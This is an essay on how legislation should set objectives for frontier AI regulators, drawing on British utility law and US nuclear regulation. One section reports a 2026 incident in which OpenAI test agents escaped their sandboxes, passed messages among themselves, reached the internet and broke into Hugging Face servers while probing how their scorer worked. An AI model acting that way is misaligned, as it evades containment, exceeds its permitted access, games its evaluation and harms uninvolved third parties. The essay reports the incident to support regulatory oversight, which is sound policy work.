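# Statutory objectives for frontier AI regulators: developers, users and affected third parties

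## What a regulator's legal objective is, and whom it can name

A statutory objective is the purpose, set by the legislature in an Act, that a regulator must pursue when it uses its powers. In setting it, the legislature also decides, explicitly or by implication, whom the regulator exists to protect. An energy regulator's objective, for example, typically concerns the people who buy gas and electricity. Officials, ministers and judges return to the wording of the objective whenever someone disputes a decision.

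Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developers are the companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A legislature that creates a regulator for these companies can direct it to protect the people who use the models, or people whom a model could injure even though they have never used it. Energy and water law offers an existing design for controlling large companies, but it protects customers. A drafter who copies that design also adopts its focus on customers, perhaps without noticing.

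### The parts of a regulator's founding law

Four kinds of provision do most of the work. A short invented statute for an AI regulator contains one of each:

> 1. The Regulator must assess every frontier model before its developer releases it.
> 2. The Regulator may order a developer to delay a release.
> 3. In acting under sections 1 and 2, the Regulator must pursue the objective of protecting the public from serious harm caused by frontier models.
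> 4. In deciding whether to order a delay, the Regulator must have regard to the benefits to users of early access and the cost to the developer of delay.

Section 1 gives the regulator a function, which is a task it has to carry out. Section 2 gives it a power, and the word "may" leaves it free to act or hold back. Without section 2, the regulator could do little about a dangerous model. Courts can read such powers broadly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Are express statutory powers needed for a regulator* reports a 2026 case in which the English High Court dismissed a challenge by Visa, Mastercard and Revolut to a decision on fee caps, based on a broad reading of the Payment Systems Regulator's general powers. The objective in section 3 matters more when the power is more general, because it is then the main guide to what the power is for.

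Section 4 appears to make a concession to developers, but it is a small one, because a duty to have regard obliges a public body only to consider a matter when deciding, not to achieve it. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Judicial guidance on the term have regard to* explains that Irish judges have held that a council did not fail to have regard to guidelines merely by acting against them. English courts do expect real thought. In a case on environmental policy reported by Estates Gazette, the test was consideration "with substance, rigour and an open mind", but the court could not intervene merely because it would have given the matter more weight. Under judicial guidance on the similar duty of "due regard", reproduced by the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland, the public body decides how much weight to give a matter, unless its weighing is irrational.

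An AI regulator would therefore comply with section 4 if it read the developer's estimate of lost sales, wrote down why it was unpersuaded and ordered the delay. If Parliament had instead put the success of the AI industry in section 3 and public safety in section 4, the regulator could dismiss safety concerns just as quickly.

British medicines law sets an objective of this kind. Section 2 of the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 lets ministers make regulations about human medicines, and their "overarching objective must be safeguarding public health". They must have regard to the safety and availability of medicines, and to the likelihood that others will see the country as a favourable place to research, test or make them. Where regulations may affect safety, ministers may make them only if they consider that the benefits outweigh the risks.

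The Lords fought over this wording. The original draft had no overarching objective, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. The University of Birmingham's *Lords take Government to task over future of medicines and medical devices* recounts that the government first proposed requiring ministers to be "satisfied" that regulations "promote" public safety. Lords Lansley and Woolf wanted ministers to "have the objective" of "safeguarding" it, which ties the duty less closely to a minister's own opinion. The enacted text is closer to the two lords' wording. Industry remained in the list of matters to consider, but the government replaced the word "attractive" with "favourable", which Laura Downey and Victoria Moore, in a later University of Birmingham post, thought only a slight improvement.

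### The same release under different rankings

Suppose that a developer plans to release a model in March. The regulator's tests suggest that the model could help attackers break into hospital computer systems, and that three more months of work on safeguards would cut the chance of a serious attack from 2% to 1%. Customers would wait three months for a product they want, and the developer would lose £200 million in sales. (The figures are invented.)

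If the Act gives the regulator two objectives of equal rank, protecting the public and promoting the AI industry, the regulator can lawfully favour either one when they conflict. Nothing in the Act sets how many pounds of lost sales would justify reducing a risk by one percentage point. On judicial review, where a court checks whether a public body acted within its legal powers and duties, the judge would ask whether the regulator had considered both objectives and reached a rational view. In practice, whoever runs the regulator at the time makes the choice, and anyone with the means to put pressure on them can influence it.

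If protection is instead the principal objective and growth a secondary one, the regulator pursues growth only so far as is compatible with protection. It first asks whether a March release is compatible with protecting the public from serious harm. If it concludes that it is not, it must delay the release, and the £200 million cannot justify going ahead. Growth still affects how the regulator protects people. If a March release to a few hundred vetted customers would hold the risk at 1%, as a full delay would, the regulator should prefer the limited release because it protects the public equally well and costs the developer less. If the ranking were reversed, the developer would release the model in March with whatever safeguards did not reduce sales.

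Even after the objectives are ranked, somebody has to decide how much protection is enough. A 1% chance of a serious attack is still a risk, and a regulator that read its principal objective as a demand for no risk could never allow a release. Arguments about growth tend to return at this stage under the name of proportionality. The medicines Act handles the problem by weighing benefits against risks. That seems fair enough for medicines, because the patient who bears the risk of a drug is usually the one it may cure. With a frontier model, the benefits may go to subscribers and the risks to a hospital that never subscribed, and the same test would let the subscribers' gains offset the hospital's losses.

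### Developers, end-users and third parties

A law on frontier AI can concern three groups. Developers train the models. End-users are the people and businesses that use a model, either directly or through a product built on it. Third parties are those a model can harm even though they did not develop, buy or use it.

A law can regulate one of these groups and protect another, and debates about AI regulation mostly concern which to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that American law should place duties on the large companies at the frontier rather than on particular models or uses. They counted five to ten such companies in the United States, and wanted the law to cover activities inside them too, such as guarding against sabotage by insiders. A statute could follow that advice and protect either end-users or third parties,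 depending on its objective.

The distinction between those two groups matters because customers can protect themselves in ways that third parties can't. A customer who dislikes a model can cancel and switch to a rival, and may be able to sue for breach of contract if the product is not what the developer promised. The economist George Stigler described a traveller's choice between rail and air as voting "with his pocketbook" in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Third parties have no such vote, did not choose the risk, and receive no share of the price the developer charges for running it.

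Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people outside the bargain, so that the parties who decide on the activity do not bear it. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer £10 million and would prevent £30 million of expected damage. If the damage would fall on customers who know about it, they will pay £30 million less for a model without the safeguard, so the developer does better by adding it. If the damage would fall on strangers, the price is the same with or without the safeguard. The developer then saves £10 million by leaving it out, and society as a whole is £20 million worse off.

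The contrast is less sharp in practice than in the arithmetic. Customers often cannot see a defect, which is one reason consumer regulators exist. Strangers can sue for negligence, but they have to prove fault and trace their loss to the model, and the losses from a large enough disaster would exceed what any developer could pay. Bad publicity also costs the developer money. Lawsuits and bad publicity therefore give the developer a reason to take some of the £30 million into account, though probably not all of it.

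### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test OpenAI was running. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the test, called ExploitGym, in which AI agents (models that act through software tools) try to exploit weaknesses in a program and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another.

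Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and some may have had no solution. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for each other inside OpenAI's systems, and then a way to reach the internet. They targeted Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and datasets, because they guessed that it might hold material about their test. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

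METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. No human had told them to attack anyone. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models; two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, and OpenAI could redact non-public information, so the counts should be treated as good estimates. In July OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been after the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

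Hugging Face had no part in the test. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, and on 17 July it got in touch in that capacity to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. Hugging Face could not have bought the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI kept it for internal research and never planned to release it.

Hugging Face, the victim, had to repair the damage. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July when the company did not yet know who had attacked it, describes how it rebuilt servers, revoked credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to the police. The company also advised its users to replace their access tokens. The agents had also used four accounts on four other services, so the harm reached people with no connection to the test or to Hugging Face.

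The same person or company can be both an "end-user" and a "third party", because these terms describe a relationship to a particular harm. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, their safety filters blocked the material, so it used a freely downloadable model on its own machines instead. In the same week, the company was therefore a victim of some frontier models and a would-be user of others.

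OpenAI reported that the incident did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. If that is right, a regulator whose objective covered only OpenAI's end-users would have found that none of them had been harmed. The invented statute above does better, because section 3 refers to the public. But the only power it gives the regulator is to delay a release, and there was no release to delay. This is a good argument for Ball and Ramakrishnan's view that the law should cover what a developer does internally.

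OpenAI bore some of the consequences itself. It delayed training runs, locked away the model and paid for new security. A defender of lighter regulation could fairly cite this as evidence that developers have their own reasons to prevent such incidents. But OpenAI chose those measures itself, after the event, and third parties had no say in whether they were enough.

### How developers' interests enter

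Few statutes name the regulated company as the party the regulator must serve. Its interests usually appear in provisions alongside the main purpose. Promotion mandates require a regulator to encourage the industry it polices, financing duties require it to ensure that companies can fund their work, and growth duties require it to consider the health of the economy. The medicines Act's reference to a "favourable place" for manufacturers is a similar provision. All of these are at least visible, and Parliament can debate them.

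Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, whatever its Act says. Stigler made the best-known case for expecting this. He wrote that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. The state can compel people, and a company that can direct that power can profit from it. An industry might seek subsidies, fixed prices, barriers against new competitors or restrictions on substitute products. Stigler thought that established companies would often prefer barriers over subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. Voters seldom stop them, because each voter loses only a little and has little reason to study the question, while each company has a lot at stake. The third parties affected by frontier AI are an especially scattered group, since most of them will not know they belong to it until something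 goes wrong.

Stigler's evidence did not fully support his conclusion. He compared the limits that American states set on truck weights in the early 1930s. States with many farm trucks allowed heavier trucks, as did states where railway journeys were long and trucks took less of the railways' trade. He attributed this pattern to the influence of farmers and railways. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, offer another explanation, taken from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Long railway journeys may indicate a thinly populated state, where a heavy truck endangers fewer people, so a regulator acting purely in the public interest could have produced the same pattern. Stigler's other test, on occupational licensing, gave results he himself called "not robust". Carrigan and Coglianese add that the United States deregulated airlines and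 trucking within a few years of the article, and that new environmental and consumer laws passed despite industry's opposition. They still think Stigler's question is the right one to ask of any regulator.

Capture is better treated as a risk that depends on the regulator's design than as inevitable, and discretion is one of the things that increases it. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues for giving officials wide discretion over frontier developers, but only on the ground that no other form of regulation could achieve the objective. Adding growth as a second, equal objective widens that discretion further, because an official can always justify giving way to a developer by saying that growth took priority in that case.

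A rule that protects the public can also suit the companies it binds. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive, and large drug companies bear the expense more easily than small ones. The American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. Compulsory testing of frontier models could likewise protect outsiders from another break-in while burdening a new developer more than OpenAI or Google. Large developers' support for a rule is therefore poor evidence, either way, about whom it protects.

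## Energy and water: regulation for the customers of a monopoly

Most houses have one water main and one electricity cable. Laying a second set down the same street would cost far more than the competition was worth, so whoever owns the existing pipes or cables has a monopoly and, if left alone, could charge very high prices. The usual answer is utility-style regulation, in which a public body controls the monopoly's prices, investment and quality of service on behalf of its customers. Ofgem does this for gas and electricity networks in Great Britain, and Ofwat for water and sewerage companies in England and Wales.

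Ofgem also licenses the suppliers that bill households for energy, and those suppliers do compete. The government's *Ofgem Review* (2026) describes the regulation of monopoly networks as a "proxy for competition". The regulator tries to keep a network's prices near what they would be if it had competitors.

### The duties of Ofgem and Ofwat

Ofgem's principal objective under section 4AA of the *Gas Act 1986* is "to protect the interests of existing and future consumers" of piped gas. Section 3A of the *Electricity Act 1989* sets the same objective for electricity. Ofgem must pursue it by promoting competition wherever appropriate, after considering whether another method would protect consumers better.

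Since 2009, the Acts have covered "existing and future" consumers, so Ofgem can charge today's customers for a cable that will mostly serve future ones. The Acts also count the government's compliance with its climate targets among consumers' interests, which gives some protection to people around the world who are harmed by climate change but have never bought British gas. A law on frontier AI could similarly define users' interests to include the safety of third parties. That protection would be weak, though, because Ofgem must take consumers' interests "as a whole", and a regulator with the same wording could trade third parties' safety off against lower prices.

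People whom the industry might injure appear further down. Ofgem must also act in the way best calculated to protect the public from the dangers of piped gas, but this duty is subject to the consumer objective and to the matters that Ofgem must have regard to. In the ranking of this Act, a bystander hurt by a gas explosion comes below a customer with a high bill. (The Health and Safety Executive, a separate body, enforces gas safety law.)

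The Electricity Act 1989 originally required the minister and the regulator to secure that licence holders could finance their activities, alongside meeting demand and promoting competition. Ofgem now only has to have regard to the need for licence holders to be able to do so. Ministers want to make consumer interests, net zero and economic growth three objectives of equal standing and to remove financing as a separate duty, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *Ofgem Review Final Report*. Argus Media's *UK gives energy regulator growth and net zero mandates* (2026) treats the mandate as already given, but changing Ofgem's duties requires legislation, as the *Ofgem Review* states. In November, the government introduced its *Energy Independence Bill* (2026), which covers regulation of the energy sector.

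Ofwat has no principal objective. Section 2 of the Water Industry Act 1991 lists several duties side by side. Ofwat must act in the way it considers best to protect consumers' interests, to ensure that companies carry out their functions properly, and to ensure that they can finance those functions, "in particular, by securing reasonable returns on their capital". The reference to returns brings water law much closer than energy law to naming investors among the people it protects. Parliament added an objective of long-term resilience in 2014, in a section headed *Primary duty to secure resilience*.

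A financing duty makes sense because a company that has spent £1 billion laying pipes cannot dig them up and sell them elsewhere. Once the pipes are in the ground, a regulator could please customers by cutting the price until it covered only running costs. Investors know this, and without some assurance they would refuse to pay for more pipes. The duty gives them that assurance, which also benefits the customers who will need those pipes.

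### How a price control works

A price control sets how much money a monopoly may collect from its customers over a fixed period, which in water is five years. The basic sum is:

> allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + (regulated asset value × allowed return)

The regulated asset value is the money that investors have put into the network and have not yet got back. Depreciation repays part of it each year, and the allowed return pays investors for waiting. An invented water company with two million households, and no other customers, might have these figures (leaving out tax and inflation):

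| Item | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Running costs | 410 |
| Depreciation | 250 |
| Return: 4% of £6 billion | 240 |
| Allowed revenue | 900 |

The £900 million divided among two million households is £450 each. Most arguments at a price review are about the items in the table. If the regulator allowed a return of 5%, investors would receive another £60 million a year and each household would pay £30 more. If it allowed 3%, each household would save £30, but investors might put their money elsewhere and leave the company unable to replace its mains.

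The price control also gives the company a reason to save. If it can run the network for £390 million, it keeps the extra £20 million until the next review, when the regulator can cut the allowance and take £10 off each bill. Real controls often share the saving with customers sooner. But a company can also save £20 million by neglecting its pipes, and for a few years neglect looks much the same as efficiency from outside. A price regulator therefore has to regulate service as well, by attaching conditions to the company's licence, checking performance and penalising failure.

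These tools let the regulator control how much the company collects, which investments customers pay for, and what investors earn. The stakes for households are large. The Cabinet Office's *Government unveils shift towards public control of vital utilities* (November 2026) reports a projected 36% rise in water bills between 2025 and 2030.

### The people downstream

Suppose the same company proposes to spend £500 million on tanks to hold the storm water that now washes sewage into a river. If the tanks last 25 years, they add £20 million of depreciation and £20 million of return to bills in the first year, a total of £40 million, or £20 per household. Customers value the cleaner river at £10 per household, or £20 million a year. Swimmers, anglers and shellfish farmers downstream, who buy their water from another company, would gain £50 million a year. The total benefit in the first year exceeds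 the cost by £30 million, but the company's customers lose £20 million, so a regulator that considered only them would reject the tanks.

The 1991 Act defines consumers' interests as their interests in the supply of water and sewerage services. It therefore probably does not protect a customer's interest in swimming in the river.

The Act does, however, place separate environmental duties on Ofwat, according to *Water Industry Act 1991 (Chapter 56)*, a summary by the UN's environment programme, UNEP. Ofwat can also act when a company runs its sewers badly. In January 2026 it reported closing three more wastewater investigations in about six months, into Wessex, Anglian and South West Water, and securing over £95 million in undertakings from them. Section 10 of the *Water (Special Measures) Act 2025* would add a duty to have regard to environmental targets, but by August 2026 ministers had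 not brought it into force.

Other bodies provide the main protection for the people downstream. The Independent's *Water companies to undergo ‘MOTs’* explains that Ofwat oversees charges, the Drinking Water Inspectorate checks that tap water is safe, and the Environment Agency and Natural England monitor the companies' effect on nature. If environmental law requires the company to build the tanks, building them becomes part of its job. Ofwat's financing duty then helps protect the river, because Ofwat has to let the company recover the cost.

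This arrangement did not protect rivers well. The Environment Agency gave the nine large companies a total of 16 stars out of 36 for 2025, the lowest since its ratings began in 2011, according to the Liberal Democrats' *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*. *Reforming the water sector* (2026), by the cross-party Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee of MPs, says that bathing water has improved since privatisation in 1989, but that companies still have too many pollution incidents and rely too much on sewer overflows.

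Rivers suffered even though the Environment Agency was responsible for protecting the environment, so Ofwat's consumer objective can't be assumed to be the cause. In its press notice, the committee puts much of the blame on the rules, since companies went on polluting "whilst remaining compliant with regulations" and nobody punished the cumulative effect of many small spills. A separate regulator can protect third parties only as well as its rules, inspectors and penalties allow. But without one, swimmers would have depended on Ofwat, which dealt mainly with other people's bills.

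### Replacing Ofwat

In 2024 the government asked Sir Jon Cunliffe to chair an Independent Water Commission. Its final report, published in July 2025, recommended that a single regulator take over Ofwat's work and the regulation of both drinking water and water companies' effect on the environment. The new regulator would also supervise companies, working much more closely with each of them than Ofwat does.

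The government accepted many of the recommendations in Defra's white paper *A New Vision for Water* (January 2026). According to Mondaq's *Water Sector Reforms*, the white paper would abolish Ofwat and give each company a dedicated supervisory team that could intervene early. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argued for similar supervision of AI developers, which carries the same risk of regulatory capture. The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee was particularly worried about capture and gave the merged regulator only tentative support. It also noted that one body would have to balance the competing claims of customers, the environment and companies' financial health. The merger makes the wording of the objective more important, because two regulators can no longer argue in public about which of those claims comes first.

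That wording does not exist yet. Ministers had promised a Water Bill in 2026, but on 2 December the Liberal Democrats complained that none had appeared, and the Cabinet Office now expects it in 2027. The committee wants the new framework in place by 2030. In the meantime Ofwat continues under its 1991 duties, and the government has announced other changes. *Regional water councils* (Hardy, 2026) described eight councils that would bring local leaders, businesses, farmers and environmental groups together to set priorities for each river basin. The government is also turning CCW, the existing consumer body, into a Water Watchdog, which will give customers a stronger advocate. Environmental groups and farmers will have seats on the councils, whose powers are still unclear.

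### Is frontier AI becoming a utility?

There is a decent case that frontier AI resembles energy and water. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and much of the cost comes before the first sale, as it does with a reservoir. Other businesses then build on the models and come to rely on them. Suppose a local council uses one developer's model to handle benefit claims, housing repairs and its telephone line, and has let go the staff who used to do the work. If the developer triples the price, or withdraws the model at a week's notice, the council is in much the same position as a household without water. A regulator with a duty to protect end-users would have many such problems to deal with.

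The comparison is weakest on the network itself. The council can reach a rival's model over the same internet connection. Switching takes some work, because someone has to rewrite instructions and test the new model on real claims, but it requires no new pipes or cables. Some capable models are also free to download. If the market did shrink to one or two suppliers, competition authorities' special powers over designated digital firms would probably suit it better than a five-year price control. Water mains last for decades, but a model can fall behind its rivals in months, so nobody could set a sensible regulated asset value for it five years ahead.

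A cap on prices would also do little for third parties. If a regulator cut the price of a subscription from £20 to £15 a month, ten million subscribers would save £600 million a year. The cut would not benefit a hospital that attackers had broken into with the model's help, and the lower price might attract a few more attackers. A cap could not have applied to the OpenAI model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because that model had no price.

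Price controls could help outsiders in one way. A regulator can add the cost of a safeguard to a monopoly's allowed revenue, and customers will pay it because they have no other supplier. A frontier developer that raised its price to fund the same safeguard might lose customers to a rival that had not adopted it. But requiring every developer to adopt the safeguard would remove most of that problem without officials having to set prices.

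A drafter who copied utility law's rules on continuity of supply uncritically could do harm. Ofgem must have regard to the need to meet all reasonable demands for electricity. This is sensible, since a power cut can kill people and an ordinary household's demand for electricity seldom threatens anyone else. But a frontier developer, unlike a water company, sometimes needs to ask what its customers want the service for. Hugging Face had a good reason for asking models to analyse an attack, and an attacker could send the same material with a plausible story. A regulator with a duty to see that reasonable demands were met would lean towards having both requests answered. It would also hesitate to order a dangerous model offline, because utility regulation treats an interruption of service as a failure.

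Utilities also cause harm in roughly predictable places. Sewage goes down a particular river, and gas explodes near a pipe, so legislators can predict who is likely to suffer and which agency should protect them. A frontier model can help someone attack a company that is on another continent and has never heard of the developer. There may be no equivalent of the Environment Agency to protect that company, which is a reason to include third parties in the AI regulator's own objective rather than rely on another body to protect them.

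### Tools worth borrowing

Some tools of utility regulation would still be useful under a different objective, most obviously the licence. Energy companies need one to operate, and Ofgem sets the conditions, monitors compliance and acts when companies break them. An AI regulator could license developers and attach conditions about how they secure and test their models. Such conditions could have applied to OpenAI's sandboxes during the Hugging Face test. The regulator could also tighten the conditions after an incident without waiting for a new Act.

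Powers to demand information matter in both water and AI because companies know far more than their regulators. A water company knows the state of its pipes, while an AI developer knows what its model did in the latest tests. The government's water plans include inspections without notice and a chief engineer inside the regulator, and the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee wants better verification of the data that companies submit. An AI regulator would need its own engineers to do the same work, with fuller access than METR's investigators had at OpenAI.

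An AI regulator should not have the water regulator's financing duty. That duty is part of a bargain in which a water company must serve its area at a controlled price and the regulator lets it earn enough to do so. Frontier developers have accepted no such obligation and set their own prices. If an AI regulator had to secure reasonable returns on their capital, any developer facing an expensive safeguard could argue that the regulator was breaching its statute.

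Special administration is the most interesting tool to adapt. When an essential supplier fails, an administrator takes over and keeps the service running until the company has a new owner or its customers have another supplier. During the energy crisis of 2021 and 2022, 30 British energy suppliers failed, and one, Bulb, went into special administration. Thames Water, which has about £20 billion of debt, may follow, and the committee's chair, Alistair Carmichael, thinks it should have entered special administration already. Under the white paper, water companies at higher risk of failure would have to keep a plan ready for an administrator to use.

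A frontier developer could also run out of money, and users such as the council would need time to switch. Third parties would worry instead about the developer's main asset, its model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone who obtained a copy could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Creditors would want to sell the weights to the highest bidder, while the security staff who guarded them looked for other jobs. An administrator could keep those staff, control who bought the weights and, if necessary, shut the model down. But utility law requires an administrator to keep the service going, so Parliament would have to give an AI administrator a different purpose, one that put the safety of third parties ahead of continuity for customers.

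## Nuclear power and aviation: safety regulators that also promoted their industry

A nuclear accident can injure people who are not the plant's customers. American nuclear law has therefore aimed since the 1950s to protect the public as a whole, which makes it a closer model for protecting third parties than energy or water law. But for twenty years the agency that enforced it also had to help the nuclear industry grow. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft and oversees airlines, had a similar duty to promote aviation for almost forty years.

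A dual mandate is a legal instruction both to promote an industry and to protect people from it. Congress moved the promotion of nuclear power to a different agency in 1974 and weakened the FAA's promotional duty in 1996. Later events give some idea of how much such changes matter.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly devoted mainly to weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 then let private companies build reactors. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute this decision mostly to the cold war. Officials worried less about a shortage of electricity than about the Soviet Union developing civilian reactors first. The Act directed the AEC both to encourage "widespread participation" in the peaceful use of atomic energy and to write rules protecting the public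 from radiation.

Electricity companies were slow to invest in nuclear power because reactors were expensive and promised no quick profit. In January 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission offered to do research for them in its own laboratories, subsidise more research by the companies, and waive charges for nuclear fuel for seven years. The same agency would also decide whether the reactors were safe. Willard Libby, one of its commissioners, feared that the technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

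The AEC wanted reactors to be safe, since one bad accident could have destroyed the industry. But nobody had much experience of running power reactors, and engineers did not yet know how steel would hold up inside one. Officials therefore had to judge each case individually, and their hopes for the industry could affect their judgement.

A consortium led by Detroit Edison tested that judgement in January 1956, when it applied to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had reservations. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway, and three trade unions sued. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961, partly because the AEC would still have to make a full safety finding before the reactor could run. (Some of its fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.)

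The AEC tried to separate its two roles internally. It put regulation under its own director in 1961 and moved the regulatory staff to a different site in 1963, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both sides. Critics continued to attack its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting. Walker and Wellock, who were both historians at the agency that replaced the AEC, conclude that its functions "proved to be incompatible" within one agency, and that its preference for military and promotional work gradually undermined public confidence in its safety programmes. Their employer had some interest in a harsh verdict, but in 1973 the AEC itself asked for the two roles to be separated.

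President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and regulation, and the new Energy Research and Development Administration, later part of the Department of Energy, took over development. Both agencies began work in January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). Safety was one reason for the change, but the U.S. Senate committee that reported on the bill also wanted to bring together the government's scattered energy research.

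After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC despite the separation. This is unsurprising, since the NRC had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, its rules and the reactors it had approved.

### Adequate protection

The NRC also inherited the AEC's safety standard. Section 182(a) of the Atomic Energy Act requires it to ensure that reactors provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The section mentions neither electricity customers nor the companies that own the plants. It also doesn't define "adequate", so the NRC has to decide which safeguards adequate protection requires.

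In the 1980s, a federal appeals court considered whether the NRC could take cost into account in backfitting, which means requiring changes to a plant that already has its licence. Under a 1985 rule, the NRC would generally order a change only if it substantially increased protection and the increase justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, argued that the Act never allowed the NRC to consider cost in these decisions.

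In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit took a position between the two. It held that the Act sets two levels of protection. The NRC must first determine what adequate protection requires, without considering cost, and impose it on every plant, even if the owner says it cannot afford to comply. Above that level, section 161 of the Act allows but does not oblige the NRC to demand further safety measures. In deciding whether to demand them, the NRC may weigh costs against benefits as strictly as it chooses.

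The judges relied partly on the fact that Congress had told agencies to weigh costs in other Acts but not in this one. They also adopted the AEC's reasoning in a 1973 case about the Maine Yankee plant. Some parties in that case had urged the agency to weigh costs against benefits when judging whether protection was adequate, and the AEC had replied that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed".

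If the court's reading of section 182(a) applied to the AI model in the earlier hospital example, the regulator could not consider subscribers' gains until the hospital, as a third party, had adequate protection.

The court added that adequate protection almost certainly does not require "zero risk", so the standard does not make every reactor unlawful. One of the three judges, Stephen Williams, declined to join the discussion of section 182(a) because he saw no dispute about it between the NRC and the campaigners. But he agreed that the NRC could consider cost when requiring more than adequate protection, and that the rule had to go back to the NRC.

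### The backfit rule

The court struck down the 1985 rule because the NRC had planned to consider costs whenever it changed its idea of what was adequate. The NRC issued a new version in 1988, which the same court upheld the following year, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989). The current text, in eCFR's *Backfitting*, distinguishes three situations:

| Reason for the change | Does the cost have to be justified? |
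|---|---|
| The plant is breaking its licence, an NRC rule or order, or a written commitment | No |
| The plant lacks adequate protection, or the NRC is redefining what is adequate | No, and if protection is inadequate the NRC must order the change |
| The plant is already adequate but could be safer | Yes, and the increase in protection must also be substantial |

Suppose the NRC learns that one type of cooling pump fails in floods. In this invented example, replacing the pumps would cost $40 million at each plant and prevent an expected $25 million of damage. If the NRC decides that the old pumps leave the public without adequate protection, it must order a remedy even though the cost exceeds the benefit. If a flood wall would give adequate protection for $30 million, the owner can ordinarily build that instead. But if the NRC decides that the public is already adequately protected, the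 rule does not let it order new pumps.

The outcome in this example depends on how the NRC classifies the old pumps. A commission that wanted to spare plant owners the expense could find the pumps adequate without mentioning money, and an outsider would struggle to prove that cost had influenced the decision. The two levels therefore work best when the regulator has to publish its reasons and someone outside the industry can challenge them. British safety law instead makes cost part of the duty itself, which is to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable.

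A statute can name the public as the group to protect and still leave the regulated company as the only party with a right to argue. Under an NRC manual issued in 1986, a plant's owner could appeal against staff decisions at each stage of a backfit, but the public had no opportunity to comment at any stage. The D.C. Circuit struck down the manual along with the backfit rule, so the court never ruled on whether excluding the public was lawful.

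The rule also shows why existing technology deserves separate attention. The Three Mile Island commission thought the NRC's first backfit rule, from 1970, let the agency neglect older plants. Other government bodies complained that it let staff impose costly changes without showing they were necessary, which made plants harder to run and may sometimes have made them less safe. Legislators will face a similar choice over upgrades to AI models already in use.

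### Efficiency and benefits enter the mission

By the 2020s many in Congress thought the NRC was too slow. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed on 9 July 2024, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include a commitment to regulate in a way that is "efficient and does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

The NRC's lawyers concluded in *Mission Statement Update Options Pursuant to Subsection 501(a) of the ADVANCE Act* (Ezell, Gamin and colleagues, 2024) that the NRC remained a non-promotional safety regulator after the ADVANCE Act. An early draft of the provision would have made it part of the NRC's mission to "improve the general welfare", but Congress dropped the phrase. The final Act required the NRC's new mission statement to be consistent with the 1974 Act, which had separated regulation from promotion. It did not change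 the legal standard of adequate protection.

In January 2025, the NRC announced a new mission statement, under which it protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology (NRC, 2025). In its previous statement, the agency promised "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" (World Nuclear News, *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*). Those words remain in the law, which a court would apply, but an engineer who joins the NRC may well read the mission statement first.

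President Trump went further in his executive order of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), accusing the NRC of guarding against remote risks while ignoring the harm of having less nuclear power. Under the order, the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", and the agency must consider the economic and national-security benefits of nuclear power when licensing reactors.

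The order presented this as what Congress had asked for, but the NRC's lawyers had read the ADVANCE Act more narrowly seven months earlier. An executive order can't amend a statute, and this one applies only as far as the law allows. If the NRC cited the benefits of nuclear power to justify a lower level of adequate protection, it would have to explain why the 1987 judgment didn't rule that out. It can consider those benefits more freely when deciding whether to require more protection than that level.

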